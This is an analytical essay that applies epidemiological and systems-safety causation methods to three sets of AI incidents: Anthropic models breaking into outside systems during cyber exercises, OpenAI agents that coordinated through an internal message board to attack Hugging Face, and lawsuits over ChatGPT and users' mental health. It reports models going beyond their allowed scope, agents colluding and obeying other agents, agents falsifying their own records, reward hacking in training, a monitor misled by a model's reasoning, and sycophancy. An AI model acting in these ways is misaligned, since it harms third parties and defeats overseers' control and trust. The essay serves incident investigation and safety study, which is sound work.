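| Internal research model | A target machine that ran for only 24 hours | Tested the internet and concluded that it was a replica |
| Early Opus 4.6 | An unreachable target; a faulty command for abandoning the task | Took outside machines for part of the exercise |

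Rothman's pies usually include a slice for components that nobody has identified, and these need one as well. Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them ended in an intrusion:

6 / 141,006 ≈ 4.3 per 100,000

The open network was necessary for these intrusions but far from sufficient. In nearly every run where the network may have been open, the model did not break into any outside system, presumably because it could solve or fail the exercise without looking elsewhere. In three of the four incidents, the model had lost its target or could not get the flag from it.

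Four models went wrong for somewhat different reasons, but all of them reached real systems because the same network was open.

### What each change would prevent

Epidemiologists measure the effect of removing a cause by the attributable fraction among the exposed, the share of cases in an exposed group that would not have occurred without the exposure. If R1 is the risk in the exposed group and R0 is the risk that the same group would have had without the exposure, the fraction is:

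(R1 − R0) / R1

(The population attributable fraction also takes account of how common the exposure is.)

For the open network, R1 is about 4.3 per 100,000. R0 is close to zero, because a model on a sealed network cannot reach an outside company unless it first breaks out, as OpenAI's models did. The fraction is therefore close to 1, and sealing the network would have prevented nearly all the cases.

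The count of runs is uncertain because it covers runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, and the search missed a set of records with internet access. The fourth incident was among the missed records, so it cannot simply be added to the six runs. Four of those six also repeated one exercise and hit the same company, which makes them poor evidence of how often intrusions occur in general. These problems barely affect the attributable fraction, which is 1 for any positive R1 when R0 is zero. They also don't make the network sufficient for an intrusion. Even if only one in a hundred of the reviewed runs really had an open path, the risk would be about 0.4 percent. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million records from a much wider range of work and found no further case as severe.

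A comparable figure for the model requires a different model in the same situation. Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, on an internet that looked real but was not. An automated auditor ran the scenario and tried to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. With the newer Opus 5 as the replacement:

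(0.82 − 0.31) / 0.82 ≈ 0.62

Replacing Mythos 5 would have prevented about 62 percent of the harmful runs, and sealing the network would have prevented about 100 percent. These figures add up to more than 100 percent because they overlap. The runs in the 62 percent needed both Mythos 5 and the open network, so they count toward both figures. Making both changes would have prevented about 100 percent of the harmful runs, the same as sealing the network alone.

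Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, is a standard example in epidemiology. A child suffers brain damage from it only if the child has the faulty genes and also eats a normal amount of phenylalanine, a component of most protein. All of the damage is therefore attributable to the genes and all of it to the diet, and doctors prevent it by changing the diet. An attributable fraction measures how much of the harm removing one cause would prevent. These fractions are not shares of responsibility, so it is a mistake to scale them down to sum to 100%.

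The missing classifiers also have a fraction near 100 percent for the three incidents that Anthropic checked. But the classifiers reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) because the instructions for the exercise describe an attack, so turning them on would have prevented the intrusions by preventing the test. The fraction doesn't measure a change's drawbacks, and sealing the network would have had very few here.

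The 62 percent figure is much less certain than the 100 percent figure. Mythos 5 acted harmfully in the replication about 19,000 times as often as models broke out of the reviewed runs, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action as harmful and partly because the scenario always included an impossible task. If this exaggeration multiplied every model's rate by the same factor, it would not affect the fraction, which depends only on the ratio between the two rates. If the auditor instead added 20 percentage points to each rate, the true rates would be 62 and 11 percent, and the fraction would rise to 82 percent.

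Another problem is that the replication was itself a simulation. In every run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, its chain of thought described the situation as fake in some way, and it was right that the situation as a whole was not real. The rate may be lower on a real network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access.

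The figure also does not apply to the other incidents. Opus 4.7, which was responsible for four of the seven intrusions, acted harmfully in only 22 percent of its replication runs. On these numbers, replacing it with Opus 5 would have made harmful action slightly more likely.

### Changing one detail at a time

Anthropic could study the incidents more directly with a method it calls resampling. Researchers take the record of a run, edit what the model sees at a chosen point, and let the model continue from there many times. They do the same without the edit and compare how often the model takes the action in question. This is an experimental form of the but-for test that gives a rate instead of a yes or no. Researchers can also vary the model by having a different one continue from the same point.

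Anthropic did this with the three incidents from July, stopping each record just before the harmful action and sampling a single turn. The rates below are approximate, and the last two columns are attributable fractions worked out from them:

| Record | Original model went ahead | Opus 5 went ahead | Mythos 5.1 went ahead | Prevented by Opus 5 | Prevented by Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
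| Mythos 5 | 77% | 0% | 15% | 100% | 81% |
| Internal research model | 100% | 100% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 83% | 52% | 18% | 37% | 78% |

Opus 5 would have prevented all of the harmful steps in one incident, about a third in another and none in the remaining one. The effect of replacing the model therefore depends on the incident, even if a newer model does better on average. The table probably overstates how well the replacements would do, since a model that holds back on one turn may go ahead on the next, in runs with a thousand turns or more. On the other hand, the replacements had to continue from another model's choices, which may have made their results worse.

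The edits to the models' surroundings show what each one was sensitive to:

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the network was real | Went ahead in about 45% of reruns, with or without them |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the scope, immediately before acting | Stopped in 90% of reruns, against 0% without it |
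| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Engaged with the company's site in 67% of reruns, against 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Engaged in 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never engaged |
| Internal research model | Permission to abandon the task, given when the target went down | Abandoned it every time within four turns |

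Signs that it lacked permission had a large effect on Opus 4.7, while further proof that the company was real had none, because the model already treated it as real. For Mythos 5, the technical signs raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, measured at the point where it committed to the upload, but its actions hardly changed. This is the strongest evidence in the assessment for recklessness, because it shows that the model did not continue only because of a mistaken belief. Only an outright statement that the host was real stopped the upload, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22 percent of reruns.

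In July, Anthropic thought it likely that a prompt with a clear scope would have kept the models off the internet. That is plausible for Opus 4.7 but doubtful for Mythos 5. A reminder lost more than half its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns, and a line in the original prompt would have been dozens of turns old when the model settled on its plan. Mythos 5 also went beyond the stated scope in most runs of the replication. But the reruns began after the model had already started on that course, and a limit stated at the outset might have prevented it from starting.

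The internal research model's results undermine another July argument. In the original run it had stopped by itself, and Anthropic had taken some encouragement from that. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would still have had a 57 percent chance of being at work 100 actions later:

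(1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

If the chances are not independent, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is nearer the truth.

Permission to abandon the task had a much larger effect. The July report had not mentioned the lack of a way to stop as a condition. It also mattered in the fourth incident, where the early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the task open. Giving a model a working way to stop is about as easy as sealing a network, and it removes some of the pressure that leads a model to look for other targets.

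Resampling has limits as a causal test. Another Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems in the longer reruns, and AI graders classified most of the results. The method also cannot show how a run would have gone if a condition had been different from the start. Comparisons between edited and unedited reruns are more reliable than the absolute rates, since errors in the setup should affect both kinds of rerun.

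### Where the first attribution misled

The conditions Anthropic identified in its first account were real, and sealing the network would have prevented more of these intrusions than any change of model. But treating the incidents as mainly operational suggested that better containment would be enough, which is true only for tests that can be sealed. A model doing research or writing software on the open internet needs the connection to do its job. In the UK test, the connection was intended and the same model still went out of bounds. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything and the safeguards are on. But when Anthropic set tasks in ordinary software work that a model could complete only by probing the limits of its environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

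The mechanism can also disable a safeguard. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reviews records after the fact, over the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the chain of thought described everything as simulated and the monitor relied on that description. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about half. As at Tempe, the defences were not independent of the failure they were supposed to catch. An investigator who recorded only "no monitoring" as a condition would recommend adding a monitor, but this one would probably have missed the incident.

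Studying the model more closely also revealed a condition that the first account had missed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without early versions of training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete something. Anthropic chose the version without them because employees found it much more usable, although it had done slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a copy of the model from midway through training, using a broader set of such tasks. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic found no single root cause, but a preference for usability seems to have been one of the conditions behind the mechanism, and inspecting the test network would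 not have revealed it.

A developer has an interest in how such an incident is classified, because a fault in a partner's test environment is less damaging to it than a fault in its product. Anthropic did, however, commit in July to approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. The September revision went against the company's interest, which is a reason to take it seriously, but Anthropic made both attributions itself. In September it announced an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks, with access to the records and employees.

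METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), does not settle the matter. It relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators of the most serious incidents to ask what "motives" drove a model's misbehavior and how training and deployment conditions produced those motives.

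## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face: analysing a control structure

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. The agents got out of a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on 26 August and concentrates on what the agents did. OpenAI published a technical report the same day, which is the main source for what its staff knew and did.

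### Why the agents attacked

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that gives each agent a program with a specified vulnerability and asks it to use that vulnerability to capture a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible because the vulnerability does not lead to the flag. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30 to 40 percent, and before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. One of them discovered it could leave messages in Artifactory, the service all the agents used to install software, and others found the messages and replied.

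OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them separate from one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They found login details already exposed on the internet, exploited unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied private data and code. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, without its usual safeguards.

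According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 unsolved ones. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Impossible tasks led agents to the board, and agents that worked for longer were also more likely to find it. OpenAI had given some agents budgets large enough to run for days.

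Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, which was all they needed to pass. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also check whether they had used the specified vulnerability. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI classifier labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. The labels overlap, and the researchers did not have time to check them carefully.

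OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better would not have deterred an agent that wanted to study the scorer. Telling the agents how OpenAI really scored them might have removed the main reason for the attack. But they could then have submitted the flags they had calculated, and OpenAI would have overestimated its models' abilities.

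Most agents that joined seem to have known the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. None tried to alert a person.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of accidents for systems in which people, software and organisations affect each other. In STAMP, a controller is any person, team or program that sets limits on a process and receives feedback about it. An accident happens when the controllers fail to keep the process within safe limits. Analysts using STAMP therefore look for limits that nobody enforced, rather than for the holes in barriers that Reason's model describes.

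This can happen even if no component fails. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthcare model that used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the US spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A test of how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

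The first message board at OpenAI is a similar case. Agents built it in May, during training, using the login details OpenAI had given them for installing software. They did not exploit any flaw. Artifactory worked as designed, but neither its design nor anything else kept users apart. Component failures mattered by July, when the agents needed previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet.

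CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents with this model. An investigator using it proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Identify the losses, the hazards that led to them, and the constraints that should have prevented those hazards.
2. Map the control structure, showing who or what constrains whom and what feedback comes back.
3. For each controller, establish what it did or failed to do, and what it believed about the process at the time. Leveson calls this picture of the process a process model.
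4. Look for feedback that was missing, late or misleading and could have corrected those beliefs.
5. Look for factors that affected many controllers at once, such as poor coordination, safety culture or pressure to save time.

The third step assumes that people usually act sensibly given what they know. An investigator who finds a bad decision therefore has to explain why it looked like a good one to the person who made it.

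### What OpenAI's controllers knew

Hugging Face suffered the main loss when intruders ran code on its servers and took private data. Two hazards led to this loss: the agents could communicate with each other, and they could reach outside systems. The corresponding constraints are that agents under test must stay separate and offline, and that someone must notice and stop them if they don't.

The control structure runs from OpenAI's managers, through the staff who run and monitor tests, to the sandbox (the isolated computer on which each agent works), Artifactory and the agents themselves. Hugging Face has its own controls on what outsiders may do with its servers. For OpenAI's side, the record supports this much:

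| Controller | Documented | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal team, late May | Saw an agent use a message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The observation did not reach the leaders of the July response | Whom the team told, and how serious it thought this was |
| On-call staff, 27 June | Traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board; advised that the run need not stop | They saw the activity as tolerable in a hacking test | Their reasons |
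| Leaders of the response, 5 to 7 July | Rebuilt Artifactory and blocked a known flaw; did not realize that the board existed or why it mattered | They thought they were dealing with a compromised server | Whether they would have kept the tests paused if they had known |
| Researchers running the tests | Launched agents without production safeguards or monitoring of their reasoning | They relied on the sandbox to contain the agents | Whether schedules influenced the restart |
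| Coordinating agents | Assigned work to other agents and told them when to wait or proceed | They expected a check on how they had obtained the flag | How far training had disposed other agents to obey |

"Documented" mostly means that OpenAI has said so, because the outside researchers did not examine its response.

The clearest failure of feedback is between the second and third rows. On 27 June, on-call staff knew that agents were communicating through Artifactory. Eight days later, after the agents' activity had taken the service down, the leaders of a new response did not know this. They removed the login details that all the agents shared, blocked the route by which agents had gained administrator rights, and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. These steps were a reasonable response to a compromised server, but they were not enough to deal with agents that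 had learned to look for each other. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

Monitoring would have provided other feedback. OpenAI already had programs that read the reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behavior after studying the incident. Still, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so even a mediocre monitor might have caught some of it.

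The agents also had no obvious way to report a problem. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person. One noted that there was no user to notify. A reporting channel might have helped in those few cases, but the other agents never looked for one.

OpenAI learned of the attack when Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. It connected the intrusion to its agents only on 20 July, after a separate alert led it to login details that the agents had stolen. The attack had ended a week earlier. Many agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that remain unclear, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

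A control map drawn before the incident would have shown the agents only at the bottom, as things to be controlled, but during the incident some of them became controllers. One agent assigned hundreds of jobs to others, and nine of 30 agents that the researchers sampled at random had received work that originated with it. In a case that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents could also restrain each other. When one asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. Reason's Swiss cheese model has no way to represent a barrier that becomes a controller, but an analyst using STAMP can add a controller to the map wherever one appears.

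Some factors affected several controllers at once. OpenAI acknowledges that such behavior does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident. Security staff were looking at a compromised service, while people who study misbehaving models might have recognized the message board as the more important finding. Kroll and colleagues describe a related pattern before the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, when pressure to launch overrode engineers' repeated warnings about the cold. OpenAI says that in its case the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

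OpenAI's remedies fall into four areas: security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Three of the four areas mainly address enabling conditions, so OpenAI seems to have given those conditions significant weight.

### Training as a rival explanation

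A map of monitors and managers does not explain why so many agents were willing to attack a company that had nothing to do with their task. The rival explanation is that OpenAI's training had rewarded similar behavior. After the attack, OpenAI used AI monitors to review past training and found that the research model had increasingly probed systems outside its tasks during one training run. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

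OpenAI gives examples of how this could happen. It asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time. Its interface did not allow this, so the agent took administrator rights over the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. The research model was also in training during the weeks when agents were using the first message board.

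This evidence shows that the behavior became more common and that rewards sometimes reinforced it, but not how much those rewards contributed to the attack. OpenAI says only that they may have contributed. The share of agents that ran on each model does not show this either, because it depends on how many agents OpenAI launched with each.

Another of OpenAI's results seems to favor the conditions. In a test it built after the incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The attributable fraction for the bare test setup would then be at least

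(100 − 1) / 100 = 0.99

But OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and "can fall" may describe the best case. Even a reliable figure of 99 percent would not be evidence against the training explanation, because good instructions can suppress a tendency that training created. Both fractions could be close to 1, as with genes and diet in phenylketonuria.

Training can appear in the same map, as a controller whose instructions are rewards. Researchers write tasks and a program that grades the results, and training adjusts the model towards whatever earns a high grade. In the two examples above, training rewarded a result the agent got by going out of bounds. Training can also go wrong by omission, if it never rewards an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. A grader that checks only the result has a poor process model, because it cannot distinguish solving a task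 from cheating. The researchers also lacked feedback, since they discovered new forms of cheating only when they reviewed the agents' reasoning after the attack.

In both explanations, a controller with poor feedback gave the wrong instruction, over weeks of training in one case and within days of an alert in the other. The rewards are also enabling conditions, because they made the intrusion more likely without carrying it out. An investigator will therefore end up examining decisions by OpenAI's staff whether they ask why the agents behaved as they did or ask about the missing monitors.

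The explanations still make different predictions. OpenAI could test them by training a copy of the research model without the episodes that rewarded cheating, then running it under the July conditions on a sealed copy of the network. If the new copy attacked about as often as the original, those rewards would not have mattered much. If it rarely attacked, they would have been a major cause. A second experiment would keep the original model but give it solvable tasks and an easy way to give up. If it still looked for other agents and ways out, that tendency would not depend on impossible tasks. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to do this kind of work by running the models involved, searching training data for similar incidents, and removing parts of the data to see how behavior changes.

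Anthropic learned a lot about its own incidents by rerunning them, but nobody can currently do this with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI shut it down and restricted access to it. That is a sensible way to treat a dangerous model, but it meant the outside researchers could not query it.

### What the investigators could not examine

The outside researchers had planned two visits but made three, spending six days on site in total, and the extra visit gave them considerably more evidence. On the first visit, OpenAI initially gave them about 80 selected transcripts. After the second, they had about 285, which contained only around 30 percent of the relevant activity. The final set covered a little over 90 percent. They learned only from this fuller set that agents had falsified parts of their own records, making it look as if a command had produced a different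 result. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. The cases they found were small experiments, but they show that an AI system under investigation may have altered its own records, a possibility the NTSB did not have to consider with the car in Tempe.

The researchers also depended on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of this reading. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

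The terms of the investigation had a larger effect on what investigators could conclude about causes. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message board and the agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July. It also did not cover how the behavior arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. Most of the seven agreed questions were about the agents: which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they collaborated. Only two concerned the circumstances. One was what instructions the agents had received, and the other, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed.

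As a result, outsiders investigated the mechanism, while OpenAI reported on most of the enabling conditions itself. Someone who read only the independent report could easily conclude that the explanation lay mainly in the agents. That impression would come from the agreed scope, which put OpenAI's training and management into what Mackie called the causal field. The scope also means that the evidence about who knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI, which has the most to lose from it.

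OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the independent report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

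Critics argued that a report on these terms could not be called independent, since OpenAI controlled both the text and any future access. Some called for investigators with powers like those of the NTSB, which can investigate an accident without a company's permission. OpenAI did invite the researchers back twice and give them the data that exposed the gaps in their earlier drafts. But it did not have to, and a company with more to hide might have stopped after two days.

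### Looking for hazards in advance

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses the same ideas before anything has gone wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. The analyst lists losses and hazards, maps the control structure, and asks how each instruction in it could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give the instruction, give it when it would cause harm, give it too early or too late, or apply it for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out what could lead a controller to do any of these things.

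Some of the results resemble the July 2026 attack. The hazards include an agent setting up unauthorized communication channels. The unsafe actions include a team delaying an agent's shutdown and an agent storing information in files to get around memory resets. Mylius published the analysis ten months before the attack, but it was not a forecast, and an analysis that produces 18 hazards and several unsafe versions of each instruction is likely to contain something that resembles a later accident. A Google pilot study that Mylius cites is better evidence that STPA is useful. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service, and Google judged that finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". However, those incidents were reliability failures in a system that was not trying to get around its controls.

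*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts for finding weaknesses in each part of a control loop, such as the controller's process model, its sources of information and any delays. These prompts could well have led someone to ask what the leaders of the July response believed about Artifactory, and how they would find out if they were wrong. But the framework covers a simple loop with one controller. The attack on Hugging Face involved several AI agents, which the framework does not yet fully address, and questions of alignment, which it does not attempt to deal with.

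Kroll and colleagues draw on the same tradition to criticize AI safety research. They think it concentrates on improving components, which for them includes aligning models, when safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and technology. OpenAI's lost warnings support this criticism. They also reject the idea of risk "from AI" as such, which is harder to reconcile with the incident. The agents spent days searching for gaps between the controls around them and shared what they found, which a component like an O-ring doesn't do. The more a component behaves this way, the more the system's safety depends on what that component is disposed to do.

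They also warn that incident exercises and similar practices "become hazards themselves if people take them to have 'solved' safety". Their warning is general, but it applies to STPA and to any other analysis that a company can complete and file. An STPA of OpenAI's test environment done in April would have been out of date by the end of May, when agents were using Artifactory in a way that its operators had not planned for. OpenAI had also tested and validated the sandbox before the agents got out of it.

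## Chatbots and mental-health harm: from single cases to populations

OpenAI also faces dozens of lawsuits over harm to the mental health of users of its chatbot, ChatGPT. In these cases the harm develops over weeks or months of conversation, often in someone who has other troubles. The causes are therefore much harder to establish than those of the Hugging Face attack, where investigators could trace most of the steps in the agents' records.

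### One death, two accounts

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it about his distress. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's despair, drew him away from his family and gave him information it should have withheld. They blame deliberate design choices rather than a malfunction. They say OpenAI, facing competition from Google and others, launched GPT-4o with features that encourage dependence: a memory for personal details, a humanlike manner, a tendency to prolong conversations, and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them). They also say that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm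 with instructions to let users feel heard and never to quit the conversation, and that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. According to the parents, their son went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

OpenAI answered that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as Claims Journal (2025) reported. In its filing, OpenAI said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts had recurred for several years before he used it, and that people he asked for help had ignored him. It also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and trusted people. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

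Both accounts consist largely of enabling conditions, because the proximate mechanism of a suicide is the person's own act and everything either side blames came earlier. The parents emphasize the product and the commercial pressure behind it, while OpenAI emphasizes their son's history and the people around him. Mackie's causal field helps explain how both can sound reasonable. OpenAI's evidence addresses why this user died when millions of others did not, with ChatGPT as background, while the parents' evidence addresses why he died in April 2025 and not before, with his history as background.

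The two accounts are compatible. In Rothman's terms, a long-standing vulnerability and months of validating replies can be slices of the same causal pie. The referrals to help don't rule out a contribution from the chatbot, because a chatbot could direct someone to a helpline on some days and reinforce his despair on others. The increase in chats after February is also inconclusive, because the new rules could have drawn him in, or he could have been getting worse for other reasons and writing more as a result.

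The answer to the but-for question also depends on the comparison. Raine might have lived if he had never used ChatGPT, if it had kept the refusal rule, or if it had alerted his parents. Researchers could resample the chatbot's replies, as Anthropic did with its own models, but nobody can observe how Raine would have responded to different ones.

A civil court can still reach a verdict, since it has to decide only what is more likely than not. Raine is among the cases in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which concerns handling similar suits together. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), 33 suits had been coordinated by 1 December 2026, and the two sides were disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can argue that its design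 was defective without having to prove negligence. The litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Eight US states filed their own suits in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

Some newer cases differ from Raine in ways that matter for causation. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, describes a 15-year-old who died by suicide and had no history of mental health problems. It also represents two people who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT gave them psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions. OpenAI cannot attribute the harm to an earlier illness if there was none, but a problem may have gone unrecorded. More lawsuits would not resolve this uncertainty, because a count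 of people who came to harm lacks a denominator, such as the number of people who used the chatbot. In *Epidemiology is about disease in populations* (2020), Ahlbom describes relating cases to the population they came from over a period of time as the core of epidemiology.

### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose thought that the causes of cases and the causes of incidence (the rate of new cases) could be quite different. A cause of cases explains why one member of a population falls ill and another does not. A cause of incidence explains why the rate is higher in one population than in another, or higher this year than last. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), Rose imagined a country where everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared its inhabitants with each other would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic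 disease, because the smokers who got it would differ from the rest only in their susceptibility. They would have to compare the country with one where people smoked less to discover the effect of smoking.

According to *Historical perspective*, an essay on the social causes of disease, the epidemiologist Leonard Syme taught students to separate the question about individuals from the one about whole populations, and pointed out in the 1970s that most research pursued only the first.

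OpenAI's defence in Raine concerns the causes of individual cases. Earlier suicidal thoughts may well explain why one user is in much more danger than another. But if OpenAI makes its chatbot more agreeable for everyone at once, the change cannot explain differences between users, even if it raises the rate of harm among all of them. Someone who studies only individual histories will keep finding individual vulnerabilities. The charge of over-focus applies here too, but the neglected factor is the AI system's behavior.

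*Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease* reviews Rose's two strategies for prevention. The high-risk strategy is to find and help the people in most danger. For a chatbot, this could mean detecting a user in crisis and offering a helpline. The population strategy is to lower everyone's risk a little, for instance by making the model less sycophantic. In its favor, Rose argued that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. For example, *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high-risk screening program?* cites a test of four dementia risk scores in which 84 to 91 percent of new cases arose among people classed as at normal risk. Suicide risk may be more concentrated than dementia risk, in which case targeting would work better.

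The population strategy also has a drawback, which Rose acknowledged. *Combating Disease Mongering* explains that each person has only a small chance of benefiting, but everyone bears the side effects. Altman described a similar problem with ChatGPT in 2025. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbots and delusions, he said OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental-health problems. He added that OpenAI could now safely relax most of the restrictions.

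### What kind of cause a chatbot is

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) adapts a distinction from air pollution research. Ambient exposure is the pollution in the shared air, and personal exposure is what one person breathes in. Ambient AI exposure reaches people through news feeds, search rankings, insurance decisions and hospital triage, whether or not they choose to use AI. Personal AI exposure is deliberate use, such as confiding in a chatbot. Regulation is the natural remedy for ambient exposure, while education can do more about personal exposure. The categories overlap, as when someone chooses to scroll through health advice that an algorithm has selected.

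People who never use AI can still be exposed to it. One person's use can also affect another person's health, which epidemiologists call interference. A lawsuit covered in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* accuses OpenAI of designing its chatbot in a way that deluded a mentally unwell man into violence against someone else. A federal judge has allowed the case to proceed but has not decided whether the accusation is true.

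AI can play at least four roles in a causal model, according to Parikh and colleagues:

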